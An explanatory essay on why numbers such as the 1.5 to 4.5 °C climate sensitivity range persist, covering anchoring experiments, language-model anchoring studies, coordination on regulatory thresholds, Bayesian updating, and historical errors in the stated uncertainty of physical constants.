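# How anchored numbers persist in AI forecasting and AI regulation, and what climate science, physics and health policy show about them

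## What it means for a number to be anchored

An anchor is a number already in circulation that later estimates or rules start from and stay close to. Perhaps the best-known candidate in climate science is the "likely" range for climate sensitivity, the long-run global warming that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause. According to Wagner and Zeckhauser's *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, that range stalled at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for over thirty-five years. Scientists may have kept re-examining the question and getting the same answer, or each new group may have started from the old range and needed an unusually good reason to leave it.

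An estimate can stay the same because of good evidence or because of habit, and the number alone doesn't show which. The same uncertainty applies to the accepted values of physical constants, the price that health services put on a year of healthy life, forecasts of when AI will reach human ability, and the cut-offs in AI law. Some of these numbers are also useful partly because they stay fixed, just as a speed limit would work badly if it changed every month, even for good reasons.

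### The anchoring effect

The anchoring effect is the measured tendency of people's estimates to stay near a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman described the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

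Psychologists often measure the effect with an anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and 1 means they followed it fully. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. Tests on people usually give 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

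Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people adjust from a starting point and stop too early. People can also supply the starting point themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, so their own unfinished sums became the anchor. A committee that makes a rough calculation in its first week could anchor on that number in the same way.

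Experts can be anchored almost as much as amateurs. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect and value a real house, using information packets that differed only in the listing price. The agents' valuations moved by about 41% of the difference in listing price, and business students' by about 48%. Part of that movement may have been sensible, because a listing price is some evidence of what a house is worth. But most of the agents did not mention it among the things they had considered.

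The basic effect also replicates, unlike many psychology findings from that era. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. All four of their anchoring questions produced larger effects than the original study had. Still, the participants in such experiments are individuals answering within minutes of seeing a number, usually on a subject they know little about. The results make it plausible, but don't show, that a panel of specialists with months to work and plenty of new data would stay near a figure for decades. Judging whether that has happened requires looking at the history of each number.

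Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce forecasts as well, so their anchoring matters too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 50 factual questions, each with a high anchor (the truth times 1.5) and a low one (the truth divided by 1.5). One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a "reliable reference source". The random numbers barely changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, nearly copied them, with an index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the scale. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-6.1 Sol's resistance to anchoring, because it answered so many questions correctly in a screening round that Jhang kept its anchoring results out of the formal tests.

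How strongly an anchor affects a model can depend heavily on how much the model knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Its median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, which it could not have known. Bose suggests that repeating the anchor may be rational if the prompt contains no other information, even though it looks like extreme anchoring.

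In any forecast, not only a language model's, closeness to an earlier number is a fault only if that number deserved less weight than it got. The random wheel deserved no weight, but some numbers deserve a lot, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) can start from the crowd's current estimate, which may be such a price. On questions from prediction markets, that estimate was the most powerful single input. A forecaster who ignored it for fear of anchoring would do worse. Published scientific estimates and expert forecasts deserve more weight than the wheel and less than the market price, and the dispute is usually over how much.

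### Why an arbitrary number can be worth keeping

Anchoring can arise from coordination as well as from defects of judgement. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if an unseen partner named the same side. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. If such people were paired at random, about three pairs in four would match, compared with one in two if everyone tossed a coin. Heads is no better than tails, but people chose it because they expected others to. An option chosen for that reason is called a focal point.

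Numbers can be focal points too. Suppose two regulators, A and B, each have to pick a cut-off (a value at which a duty begins to apply), and firms save money only if both pick the same one. They can pick 7, which is already in use, or 8, which suits everybody slightly better. The first figure in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B picks 7 | B picks 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A picks 7 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
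| A picks 8 | 0, 0 | 12, 12 |

Both regulators would rather be at 8, but if one moves alone, its payoff drops from 10 to 0. If A thinks B will switch with probability *p*, switching is worth 12*p* to A and staying is worth 10(1 − *p*), so A should switch only if *p* is above 10/22, or about 45%. When the two can't make a joint promise and 7 has been in every document for years, *p* may be far below that. Staying at 7 is then rational, even if whoever first wrote it down chose it arbitrarily.

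The same arithmetic shows the limit of this argument. If matching at 8 were worth 100, a 10% chance of the other side moving would be enough to justify moving. So coordination can justify keeping a mediocre number, but the justification weakens as the number gets worse. It could be a defence of, say, the threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in some American AI rules, provided someone also examines what is lost by keeping it.

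Regulators can make 7 the right cut-off by agreeing on it, but agreeing on an estimate of how much the planet will warm doesn't make the estimate accurate.

Some numbers are both estimates and common reference points for different groups. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (1998) coined the term "anchoring device" for an agreed number that holds scientists and policymakers together while the underlying science changes. Their example was climate sensitivity. Star and Griesemer proposed a broader term from sociology, "boundary object", in 1989. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* explains it as a concrete or abstract thing that different groups can all use and act on without agreeing exactly what it means.

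Lahn's example is the global warming potential, a conversion rate that turns a quantity of methane, say, into the quantity of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The rate depends heavily on how many years of warming one counts, because the gases stay in the air for different lengths of time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore published rates for three time horizons, as "candidates for discussion". Policymakers treated the metric as a plain fact about the climate and used it to calculate emission allowances and price carbon credits, while scientists continued to treat it as a debatable simplification. The metric was useful because both groups could work with it, but a reader who saw the number in a treaty would have seen no sign of the debate.

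Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC put too much emphasis on this kind of agreement. They thought this emphasis drew attention to the expected outcome, and that the figures for that outcome then became anchors in policymakers' minds. In their view, more extreme possibilities, which a consensus may leave out or play down, got less attention than they deserved.

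### How far new evidence should move an old estimate

To call an estimate anchored is to say that it moved less than it should have, so one needs some idea of how far it should have moved. The simplest case has a standard answer. Take two estimates of the same quantity that are independent, unbiased and roughly normal (their errors follow a bell curve). Give each a precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The precisions add. If the old estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the new one has 1.0, then

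$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{1.5^2}+\frac{1}{1.0^2}\approx 1.44,\qquad \sigma\approx 0.83$$

The combined estimate is more precise than either estimate alone. Its centre is an average weighted by precision, which here gives the new estimate about 69% of the weight. If the old centre was 3.0 and the new one is 4.0, the combined centre should be about 3.7. A committee that looked at both estimates and published 3.1, with the old standard deviation of 1.5, would need to explain why it moved the centre so little and left the standard deviation unchanged.

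That calculation depends heavily on the studies' errors being independent. Two studies often share data, methods or a favourite model, and then they share errors too. If the errors in this example have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination has a standard deviation of about 0.98, hardly better than the new study alone. Ten papers that all use one dataset may justify very little change in an estimate, and an outsider who counts papers will wrongly conclude that the estimate is anchored.

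We can check forecasts for improper updating even when nobody can put a standard deviation on the evidence. A forecaster who is at 30% today and expects to be at 40% next month should say 40% today. More generally, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision from the current forecast. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned this rule into a test for language models. They regressed each change in a model's stated belief on its starting belief, where a slope of zero is consistent with proper updating. Across many models and several kinds of question, including event forecasting, they found that the starting belief predicted the change, typically because models grew more confident in whatever they had leaned towards initially.

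Moving too little is a different failure, which Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) measured more directly in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*. They paired forecasting questions with later news items, making 1,613 pairs, and compared the models' revisions with those of the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. The small open models they tested often moved in the right direction but by much less than the crowd. The crowd is only a stand-in for the ideal forecaster and could be slow itself. A forecaster who keeps reacting too little will make repeated revisions in the same direction, each catching up with old news. Two or three such revisions prove little, since a forecast that responds fully to news can also move the same way several times by chance.

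There is an important exception to all this. The rule for combining estimates assumes that the old standard deviation was honest, and often it wasn't. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The truth fell outside about 30% of the time, for sophisticated judges as well as naive ones. (They blamed this partly on anchoring too: people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it to reach a proper upper or lower limit.)

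Suppose a committee published a standard deviation of 1.0 when its evidence justified 1.5. Years later, a good independent study produces an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.34. Combining it with the old evidence, at the justified 1.5, gives a standard deviation of 1.0. If the central estimate is also unchanged, the new committee should publish the same range as the old one. That range was overconfident when first published but is now about right, because the new study has cut the justified standard deviation by a third.

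So an unchanged range can be a sign of progress. But that explanation is also very convenient for anyone defending a stuck number, so it needs some reason, apart from the lack of movement, to think that the old range was too narrow. If the old range came with no stated probability of containing the true value, there may be no way to check whether it was.

### Questions to put to each number

Four questions help to separate a number that evidence has held in place from one that people have merely kept.

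1. Can anyone reproduce the derivation? That means starting from the data and assumptions that the original document gives and arriving at the same figure. When nobody can, the number probably came from judgement, rounding or a compromise. For a cut-off that may be acceptable. For an estimate it is a real problem, because nobody can say which input a new finding ought to correct.

2. Did the evidence change while the number did not? The rule for combining estimates gives a rough idea of how much movement to expect, after allowing for shared errors and for an old range that was too narrow. New evidence can also just happen to agree with the old.

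3. Did the number's meaning change? The digits can survive while the claim behind them becomes a different one. A range that began as the spread of a few models' results may later pass for a range with a stated probability of containing the truth. A cut-off in dollars that nobody adjusts for inflation catches smaller and smaller cases each year, though no one ever voted to lower it.

4. Do departures from the number need more justification than agreement with it? Imagine researchers who publish at once when they match the accepted value and spend six months hunting for mistakes when they don't. Their published results will cluster around the old value even if every measurement was honest and nobody felt any pull. With a shared cut-off, some extra burden on whoever wants to change it is fair, since other people have built forms, contracts and laws around it. With an estimate, the extra scrutiny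 is fair only so far as the old value has earned it, and results that agree with it should get a comparable check.

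## Climate sensitivity: the range of 1979 and its forty years

In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the US National Academy of Sciences how carbon dioxide would affect the climate and how reliable the answer was. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met at Woods Hole for five days in July and conferred for some weeks afterwards. They concluded in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth's surface by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, most probably by about 3 °C. The IPCC published the same range in 2013 and did not adopt a clearly narrower one until 2021.

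### How the panel arrived at the range

Doubled carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square metre. The surface then warms until the outgoing heat has made up the difference, so the eventual warming is

$$\Delta T=\frac{\Delta Q}{\lambda}$$

Here ΔQ is the 4 watts, and λ is the number of extra watts per square metre that escape for each degree of warming. If only the temperature changed, λ would be about 4 and the warming about 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. The extra vapour roughly halves λ and so doubles the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground, which adds some more warming. Clouds can increase or reduce the warming, and the panel thought the treatment of clouds was one of the weakest parts of the computer models.

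From simple calculations of this kind, the panel put λ at 1.7 ± 0.8, which corresponds to a warming of 1.6 to 4.5 °C, with 2.4 °C as a likely value. Because the warming is calculated by dividing by λ, the symmetric uncertainty in λ produces a lopsided warming range, with the top 2.1 °C above the likely value and the bottom 0.8 °C below it. Almost thirty years later, Knutti and Hegerl (2008), in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, still saw fundamental difficulties in ruling out high values.

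The headline range, however, came from three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. The panel had five results, three from Syukuro Manabe's group in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA.

| Model run | Warming for doubled CO₂ | How the panel got it |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | about 3 °C (one hemisphere) | published paper |
| Manabe 2 | about 3 °C (one hemisphere) | manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | about 2 °C (whole globe) | personal communication |
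| Hansen 1 | 3.5 °C (whole globe) | research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | 3.9 °C (whole globe) | personal communication |

Manabe had run the third model only with quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the panel halved its warming. The panel cautioned in a note that halving may not be quite right, since that run melted all the Arctic's summer ice. The five results were also far from independent, because they came from two families of models and ocean currents carried no heat in any of them.

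The panel then judged whether each family of models probably overestimated or underestimated the warming. Hansen's models carried moisture and cloud too high into the atmosphere, which exaggerates the warming, and Manabe's did not carry them high enough. The edge of the snow and ice was too close to the equator in Hansen's first model, which also exaggerates the warming, and too close to the pole in two of Manabe's, which reduces it. So the panel took its lower bound of 2 °C from Manabe's series and its upper bound of 3.5 °C from Hansen's first model, which it considered more realistic than his second.

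Finally, the panel added margins for error. It subtracted only 0.5 °C from the lower figure of 2 °C, because it had found no evidence of a feedback that would cool the planet appreciably. It added 1 °C to the upper figure of 3.5 °C, because it was less sure about high clouds. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel called the estimates from the two series "at best informed guesses".

The usual story is simpler. Manabe's recollection of the meeting, published by the journalist Richard Kerr in 2004, was that he told the panel on the first day that his model warmed by 2 °C, and Hansen reported 4 °C a day later. Charney then picked half a degree as a reasonable error, subtracted it from Manabe's number and added it to Hansen's. RealClimate (2005), a blog that climate scientists write, used this story to argue that the range stood on "rather shaky grounds", and Gavin Schmidt (2006) repeated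 it there in *Climate sensitivity*.

The two stories give the same endpoints but use different sums, and the panel's report supports only the version with unequal margins. Hansen's "4" is presumably the 3.9 °C of his second model, which the panel set aside when choosing an upper bound. Manabe may still have remembered correctly. Charney could have worked out the endpoints with a quick sum in the room, before the panel found a physical justification for them in the following weeks.

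The anecdote also leaves out the comparison of the models' errors, which was the most skilled part of the work. Hansen (2024), in *Charney's Puzzle*, recalls that Charney was happy to have two models that disagreed, because he could see how their assumptions changed the answer. Although anyone can repeat the panel's arithmetic today, the margins of 0.5 and 1 °C cannot be derived from data. The simpler calculation, which gave 1.6 to 4.5 °C, seems to support the panel's range, but that support would be weaker if the panel already had the result when they chose the margins. The report does not record which came first.

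### The same digits with different probabilities

Charney and his colleagues summarised their estimate as 3 °C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". Traditionally, a probable error marks an interval with a 50% chance of containing the true value, but the panel may not have meant the term so strictly. According to Hansen, Charney later explained that the chance was at least 50%. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, write that the panel did not try to quantify the probability. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, read Charney as calling values outside the range unlikely, which is a stronger claim than an even chance. They add that the IPCC, in its 2001 report, formally gave the range a probability of 66 to 90%.

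| Assessment | Range (°C) | Chance of containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 | "probable error", by tradition 50% |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none stated |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5 | none stated |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 66 to 90% |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 | at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 | at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 | at least 66% |

Going from 50% to 66% with the same digits is a bigger change than it looks. Under a normal curve, a 50% interval extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the centre, and a 66% interval extends 0.954. The same ±1.5 °C therefore implies two different spreads:

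$$\sigma_{50}=\frac{1.5}{0.674}\approx 2.22,\qquad \sigma_{66}=\frac{1.5}{0.954}\approx 1.57$$

The second is about 30% smaller. The implied chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C falls from about 9% to about 3%, which matters a great deal for worst-case planning.

Precision almost exactly doubles, as it would if scientists had added one independent body of evidence as good as everything the 1979 panel had and centred on the same value. So if the panel did mean 50%, scientists learned something while the range stayed the same, though not much for two or three decades of satellites, ice cores and faster computers.

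The normal curve is only a rough approximation. With a standard deviation of 2.22, it also gives a 9% chance that extra carbon dioxide cools the planet, although the panel had concluded that the warming would not be negligible.

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, explains the lack of progress differently. He told Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*, that the panel's uncertainty was "way, way too small" for what people knew in 1979. He thinks scientists learned more about the climate but also discovered how much they had been missing, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out in the published range.

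The panel's report gives this explanation some support. The panel had two families of models, mostly unpublished, and did not use past climates or the warming already measured to set either end of its range. Its central estimate of 3 °C has held up well, but that can't show whether the range around it reflected the real uncertainty. Dessler's defence is also stronger for earlier decades than for recent years. He added that he could argue the range as it stood in 2018 *overstated* the uncertainty, which would mean that the IPCC had by then kept it too wide.

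### What kept the range in place

In 1998, van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an anchoring device. They found that scientists had kept its two numbers through two decades of assessments, even as climate science changed a great deal, by repeatedly adapting what the numbers stood for. As Lahn summarises their account, climate sensitivity began as a tool for modellers, who doubled the carbon dioxide in each model and compared the warming. Assessment writers then used the spread of the models as shorthand for how much warming to expect. By the mid-1990s, policymakers were treating sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet.

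Bert Bolin sat on Charney's panel in 1979. In 1995, as chairman of the IPCC, he addressed the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, in Berlin, and gave governments the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C as one of his main messages. That created a demand for researchers to determine the real planet's sensitivity, a different task from comparing models.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought that the stable range helped these groups to work together. It may well have, but that is a weaker explanation of why assessors kept it. The negotiators in Berlin would hardly have stopped working together if Bolin had given them 1.8 to 4.2 °C instead. It is also hard to tell from successive reports whether assessors were protecting a useful number or had no good reason to change it.

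The record of the IPCC's *Workshop on Climate Sensitivity* (2004) gives more direct evidence of how scientists handled the range. About 100 experts met in Paris for the workshop, ahead of the 2007 report, and one of its stated aims was to start determining whether 1.5 to 4.5 °C was still appropriate. One group of modellers asked whether "peer pressure" affected the sensitivities of their models, and answered that nobody tunes a model to a chosen sensitivity in advance. Another group warned of a "caveat of convergence", meaning that modelling teams would unintentionally tend to avoid producing outliers.

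The modellers' own list of recent changes fits that warning. Two teams, one American and one Japanese, had made improvements that raised a low sensitivity. Two others had lowered a high one, and one of those, also Japanese, noted that a different choice could still produce a high value in an experimental version. The models available at the meeting ran from 2.6 to 4.0 °C, against 2.0 to 5.1 °C for those in the 2001 report. (The modellers themselves thought it too early to conclude that the range had narrowed, because several models were missing.)

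Fixing errors in the models would produce much the same pattern, though, because extreme results are more likely than middling ones to contain large errors, and correcting those errors tends to move results towards the middle. A later generation of models is also evidence against strong peer pressure. According to Hausfather, about 35% of the models made for the IPCC's 2021 report had sensitivities above 4.5 °C, and 18% were above 5 °C.

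Some participants in Paris proposed an open expert assessment of models with very high or very low sensitivities. Checking only the extremes would miss a model whose sensitivity is 3 °C because two large errors cancel.

Old judgements could also enter new estimates openly, through the prior in a Bayesian calculation, which is the set of probabilities given to each value before the new evidence comes in. In a comment under Schmidt's post, Annan pointed out that one series of published estimates combined the recent warming trend with an expert prior that, he thought, dated from the 1980s, so the anchor was an input to the calculation. Other researchers tried to do without an anchor by using a prior that made every value from 0 to 20 °C equally likely, but this was no better. Such a prior treats a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C as ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C, even though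 it looks neutral. Annan blamed priors of this kind for many of the alarming high estimates then in circulation.

### Two changes that cancelled out

The range did move in 2007, when the IPCC raised the lower bound to 2 °C. In 2013 the IPCC lowered it back to 1.5 °C. It had new evidence for the reversal, although the return to the earlier figure looks at first like anchoring.

That evidence came from new estimates of sensitivity based on thermometer records and the heat stored in the oceans, and these estimates were low. Hausfather cites an influential 2013 paper by Alexander Otto and colleagues, which put sensitivity at 1.2 to 3.9 °C with a best estimate of 2 °C. Since this body of evidence pointed to 2 °C and others to 3 °C, widening the range downwards was defensible.

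Later work explained most of the disagreement. The feedbacks that amplify warming depend on where the warming happens, and some regions with strong feedbacks, such as the Southern Ocean, have barely started to warm. Kate Marvel and colleagues took the method used on the thermometer record and tested it on climate models, whose true sensitivity researchers can calculate directly. The models' true sensitivity averaged 3.1 °C, but the method gave only 2.3 °C for simulations of the past century, and 1.8 °C when the models had to follow measured sea temperatures. So the step back in 2013 was a reaction to real studies that probably underestimated sensitivity.

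Charney's range had survived a challenge thirty years earlier because that challenge rested on a similar error. In 1983 a larger Academy report put sensitivity near or below the bottom of the range, on the assumption that the oceans delay warming by 15 years however sensitive the climate is. Hansen explains that the delay depends strongly on the sensitivity and can last for centuries. If much of the eventual warming has yet to appear, a small observed warming is compatible with a high sensitivity.

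Even so, in 2013 the IPCC returned to exactly the old lower bound, 1.5 °C, rather than 1.4 or 1.7 °C. This could easily be a coincidence, because assessors round to half a degree. But a familiar bound needs less explaining than a new one, and the thermometer studies gave no particular reason to choose 1.5 °C.

The reversal caused more excitement outside the assessments than its practical importance deserved. Scientific American reported that climate sceptics took it as proof of earlier exaggeration, while some bloggers wondered whether the IPCC was trying to avoid a fight with the sceptics. Schmidt called the change's policy implications "pretty minor".

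### How a new assessment narrowed the range

Annan and Hargreaves, whose paper Schmidt described when it came out, had calculated a narrower range by 2006. They combined three constraints that were individually weak. Warming in the 20th century allowed anything from 1 to 10 °C, cooling after volcanic eruptions allowed 1.5 to 6 °C, and the last ice age allowed everything up to about 6 °C. Each constraint excluded some values that the others allowed, and together they gave a value near 3 °C, with 95% limits of 1.7 and 4.9 °C. If the distribution was roughly normal, its 66% range was about 1.6 °C wide. The IPCC's range was 2.5 °C wide in 2007 and 3 °C wide in 2013.

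Paul Baer, arguing with Annan in the comments, suspected that the three constraints were not independent because they shared assumptions, for instance in how researchers estimate the heating or cooling influences in each period. Shared errors would make the combined range too narrow. Annan replied that he saw no plausible link between errors in satellite data and errors in sediment cores, and that errors running in opposite directions would make the true range even narrower. The experts in Paris had been more cautious in 2004, when they thought that nobody could yet merge the published probability curves into one because each study had used different priors and covered different uncertainties.

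The IPCC therefore had a methodological reason for keeping a wide range, and more measurements alone would not have removed it. It took a separate project to make the evidence comparable and check it for shared errors. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, made clouds and climate sensitivity one of its "grand challenges" in 2012. About 30 specialists met at Ringberg Castle in Germany in 2015, and Sherwood and 24 co-authors published their assessment in 2020.

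Sherwood and colleagues first defined the sensitivity they were estimating, because earlier studies had used vague or differing definitions and some of their disagreements came from those definitions rather than from the climate. They extrapolated from the first 150 years after a hypothetical, sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide to the warming at which incoming and outgoing heat would balance again. Half that warming is the effective sensitivity for a doubling, *S*, which approximates Charney's sensitivity but is easier to connect with evidence.

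They then took three lines of evidence separately:

- Physical processes: how water vapour, snow and ice, and six kinds of cloud response change the amount of heat that escapes.
- The historical record: how much the planet has warmed since the 19th century, corrected for the uneven pattern of that warming.
- The deep past: how cold the last ice age was, and how warm two much older periods were.

For each line they asked how probable the evidence would be if *S* were 2 °C, or 3, or 5. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies the answers together:

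$$p(S\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)\;\propto\;p(S)\,p(E_1\mid S)\,p(E_2\mid S)\,p(E_3\mid S)$$

The first factor on the right is the prior and the other three are the lines of evidence. A value of *S* comes out as likely only if it has reasonable support from all of them. The multiplication is valid only if, for any given *S*, the errors in the three lines are independent of one another. Sherwood and colleagues therefore devoted a chapter to possible shared errors, and repeated the calculation with other priors and with weaker assumptions about the evidence.

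The 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C under all those tests. All three lines of evidence were hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2 °C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C came from the last ice age, because a planet that sensitive should have been colder then than it was.

Charney's panel had based its range on the sensitivities of climate models. Sherwood and colleagues left those sensitivities out, arguing that models do not represent everything scientists know about feedbacks and are not fully independent of the temperature record. They did use models to work out what observations to expect at each value of *S*, and acknowledged that model errors could therefore still affect all three lines of evidence at once. The decision turned out to be well timed, because the new generation of models had higher sensitivities. These would have raised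 the upper bound if assessors had still been taking their range from the spread of the models. Instead, assessors could judge the models against an independent estimate.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a best estimate of 3 °C. Jochem Marotzke, one of the report's lead authors, credits the Sherwood paper with most of the momentum towards the narrower range. In *The newest IPCC report*, he notes that the range had halved and that the lower bound had moved further than the upper one. He also recalls that the project almost didn't happen in that form. At the meeting that chose the grand challenges, the proposal on clouds had drifted towards aerosols (fine particles in the air), and he used his position as session chairman to steer it back to sensitivity.

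This history supports a moderate charge of anchoring. The centre of the range stayed near 3 °C because evidence kept pointing there. The width is harder to defend, at least after 2006, because a published calculation already gave a range about half as wide. The IPCC ignored it mainly because nobody had yet thoroughly checked whether the evidence was independent. A group whose whole task was to derive the range from scratch finally changed it. An assessment that has to cover all of climate science, with the previous report at hand, is less likely to start from scratch.

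### The dispute since 2020

Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, thinks the new range is too high. In a re-analysis published in 2022, he kept the equations of Sherwood and colleagues but replaced their prior, which he considered subjective, with one computed by a mathematical rule. He also corrected what he regarded as errors in their likelihoods, which express how well each value fits the evidence, and used input data that were newer or, in his view, better justified. His 66% range was about 1.75 to 2.7 °C, which barely overlaps with theirs. In *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), Lewis defended his work against later criticism and again described the narrowing of 2020 as a claim.

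Sherwood has maintained that the published probabilities are still roughly valid. He argues that studies with tighter ranges tend to leave out structural uncertainty, the chance that a whole method or an assumed relationship is wrong. That is a good objection to the narrowness of Lewis's range, but it doesn't by itself show that the centre is wrong. Showing that would require examining the inputs one at a time, which explicit methods have made possible. In 1979 a critic could only have disputed Charney's margins by offering a different informed guess.

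Hansen, whose model supplied the top of the original range, thinks the IPCC's estimate is too low. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) conclude with more than 99% confidence that sensitivity is substantially above 3 °C. Their case depends partly on aerosols, which reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. They argue that this cooling strengthened between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate. If aerosols offset more warming than assessors thought, greenhouse gases must have caused more, and the climate must be more sensitive. They attribute the IPCC's lower figure to too much reliance on global climate models. That criticism applies more to the older assessments than to the assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, who left out the models' own sensitivities.

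Lewis and Hansen cannot both be right. The IPCC's range lies between their estimates, which is not evidence for it, because a wrong range can also have critics on both sides. The stress tests that Sherwood and colleagues ran are a better reason to trust it, since they moved the 66% range by at most 0.6 °C. But Sherwood and colleagues conceded that judging the uncertainty in each line of evidence is ultimately subjective, and Lewis and Hansen mostly dispute such judgements.

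It is less clear that forty years of a wide range did much harm outside science. Sherwood and colleagues cite an estimate that halving the uncertainty would be worth about $10 trillion, but only if governments turned the information into the best possible policy. Hausfather reports a much more modest result from Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, who found that a sensitivity near 2 °C would give the world only about a decade more to reach net-zero emissions. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, simulate an economy in which policymakers either do or do not revise their plans when the estimate changes, and plan for either the expected sensitivity or the 99th percentile. The choice between planning for the expected value and planning for the 99th percentile could easily matter more than the published range, because policymakers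 who plan for the average can ignore a change in the tails that would affect plans for the worst case.

Climate researchers have treated another long-lived number, the top emissions scenario, differently. Projections of future warming need an assumption about emissions as well as a sensitivity, and for over a decade the highest standard scenario had human activity adding 8.5 watts per square metre of heating by 2100. In 2026 the researchers who design the common scenarios for climate models lowered the top one because cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions had made such a high path implausible. Emissions figures come out every year, so a gap between a scenario and actual emissions can become clear within a decade or so, whereas the full warming from doubled carbon dioxide would take centuries to observe. The designers also only had to choose a new path, not establish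 a fact about the planet. A drawback of the change is that new projections for the top scenario are no longer directly comparable with the old ones.

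## Constants of physics: expert ranges checked against later measurements

We can check old estimates of the constants of physics against later, far more precise measurements, whereas nobody can yet check the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C against the planet's true sensitivity. For example, we can now work out whether an error of ±4 stated in 1941 was large enough to include the value measured since.

### How often the truth fell outside the range

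In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), Henrion and Fischhoff checked expert ranges against later measurements for the speed of light, Planck's constant, the charge and mass of the electron, Avogadro's number and some other quantities. For the speed of light, they used measurements going back to the nineteenth century and the values specialists recommended between 1929 and 1973.

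Their "surprise index" is the share of results that lie more than 2.3 standard deviations from the later value. It should be 2% if errors are normally distributed and as large as the experimenters stated. Jeng explains in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the old results for every constant but one were scattered too widely around the correct value, so physicists had systematically understated their errors.

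*Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), used this finding to warn of overconfidence among experts. It noted that for about 25 years the stated range for the recommended speed of light excluded today's value. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because a range of one standard deviation should miss the true value about a third of the time, and one error repeated for 25 years should count only once.

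*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compares a larger sample of 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics. In each pair, the new error was at most a quarter of the old one. Between 15 and 30% of the old values were more than two standard deviations from the new ones, against an expected 5%. About 5% were more than four standard deviations away, which should happen less than once in 10,000 cases. Shlyakhter excluded misses of ten or more standard deviations, so the full record was probably worse.

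Overconfidence differs from anchoring, though. When laboratories underestimate their own errors, their results scatter around the true value too widely for their stated errors, whereas anchoring makes results agree too closely with one another or with an expected value.

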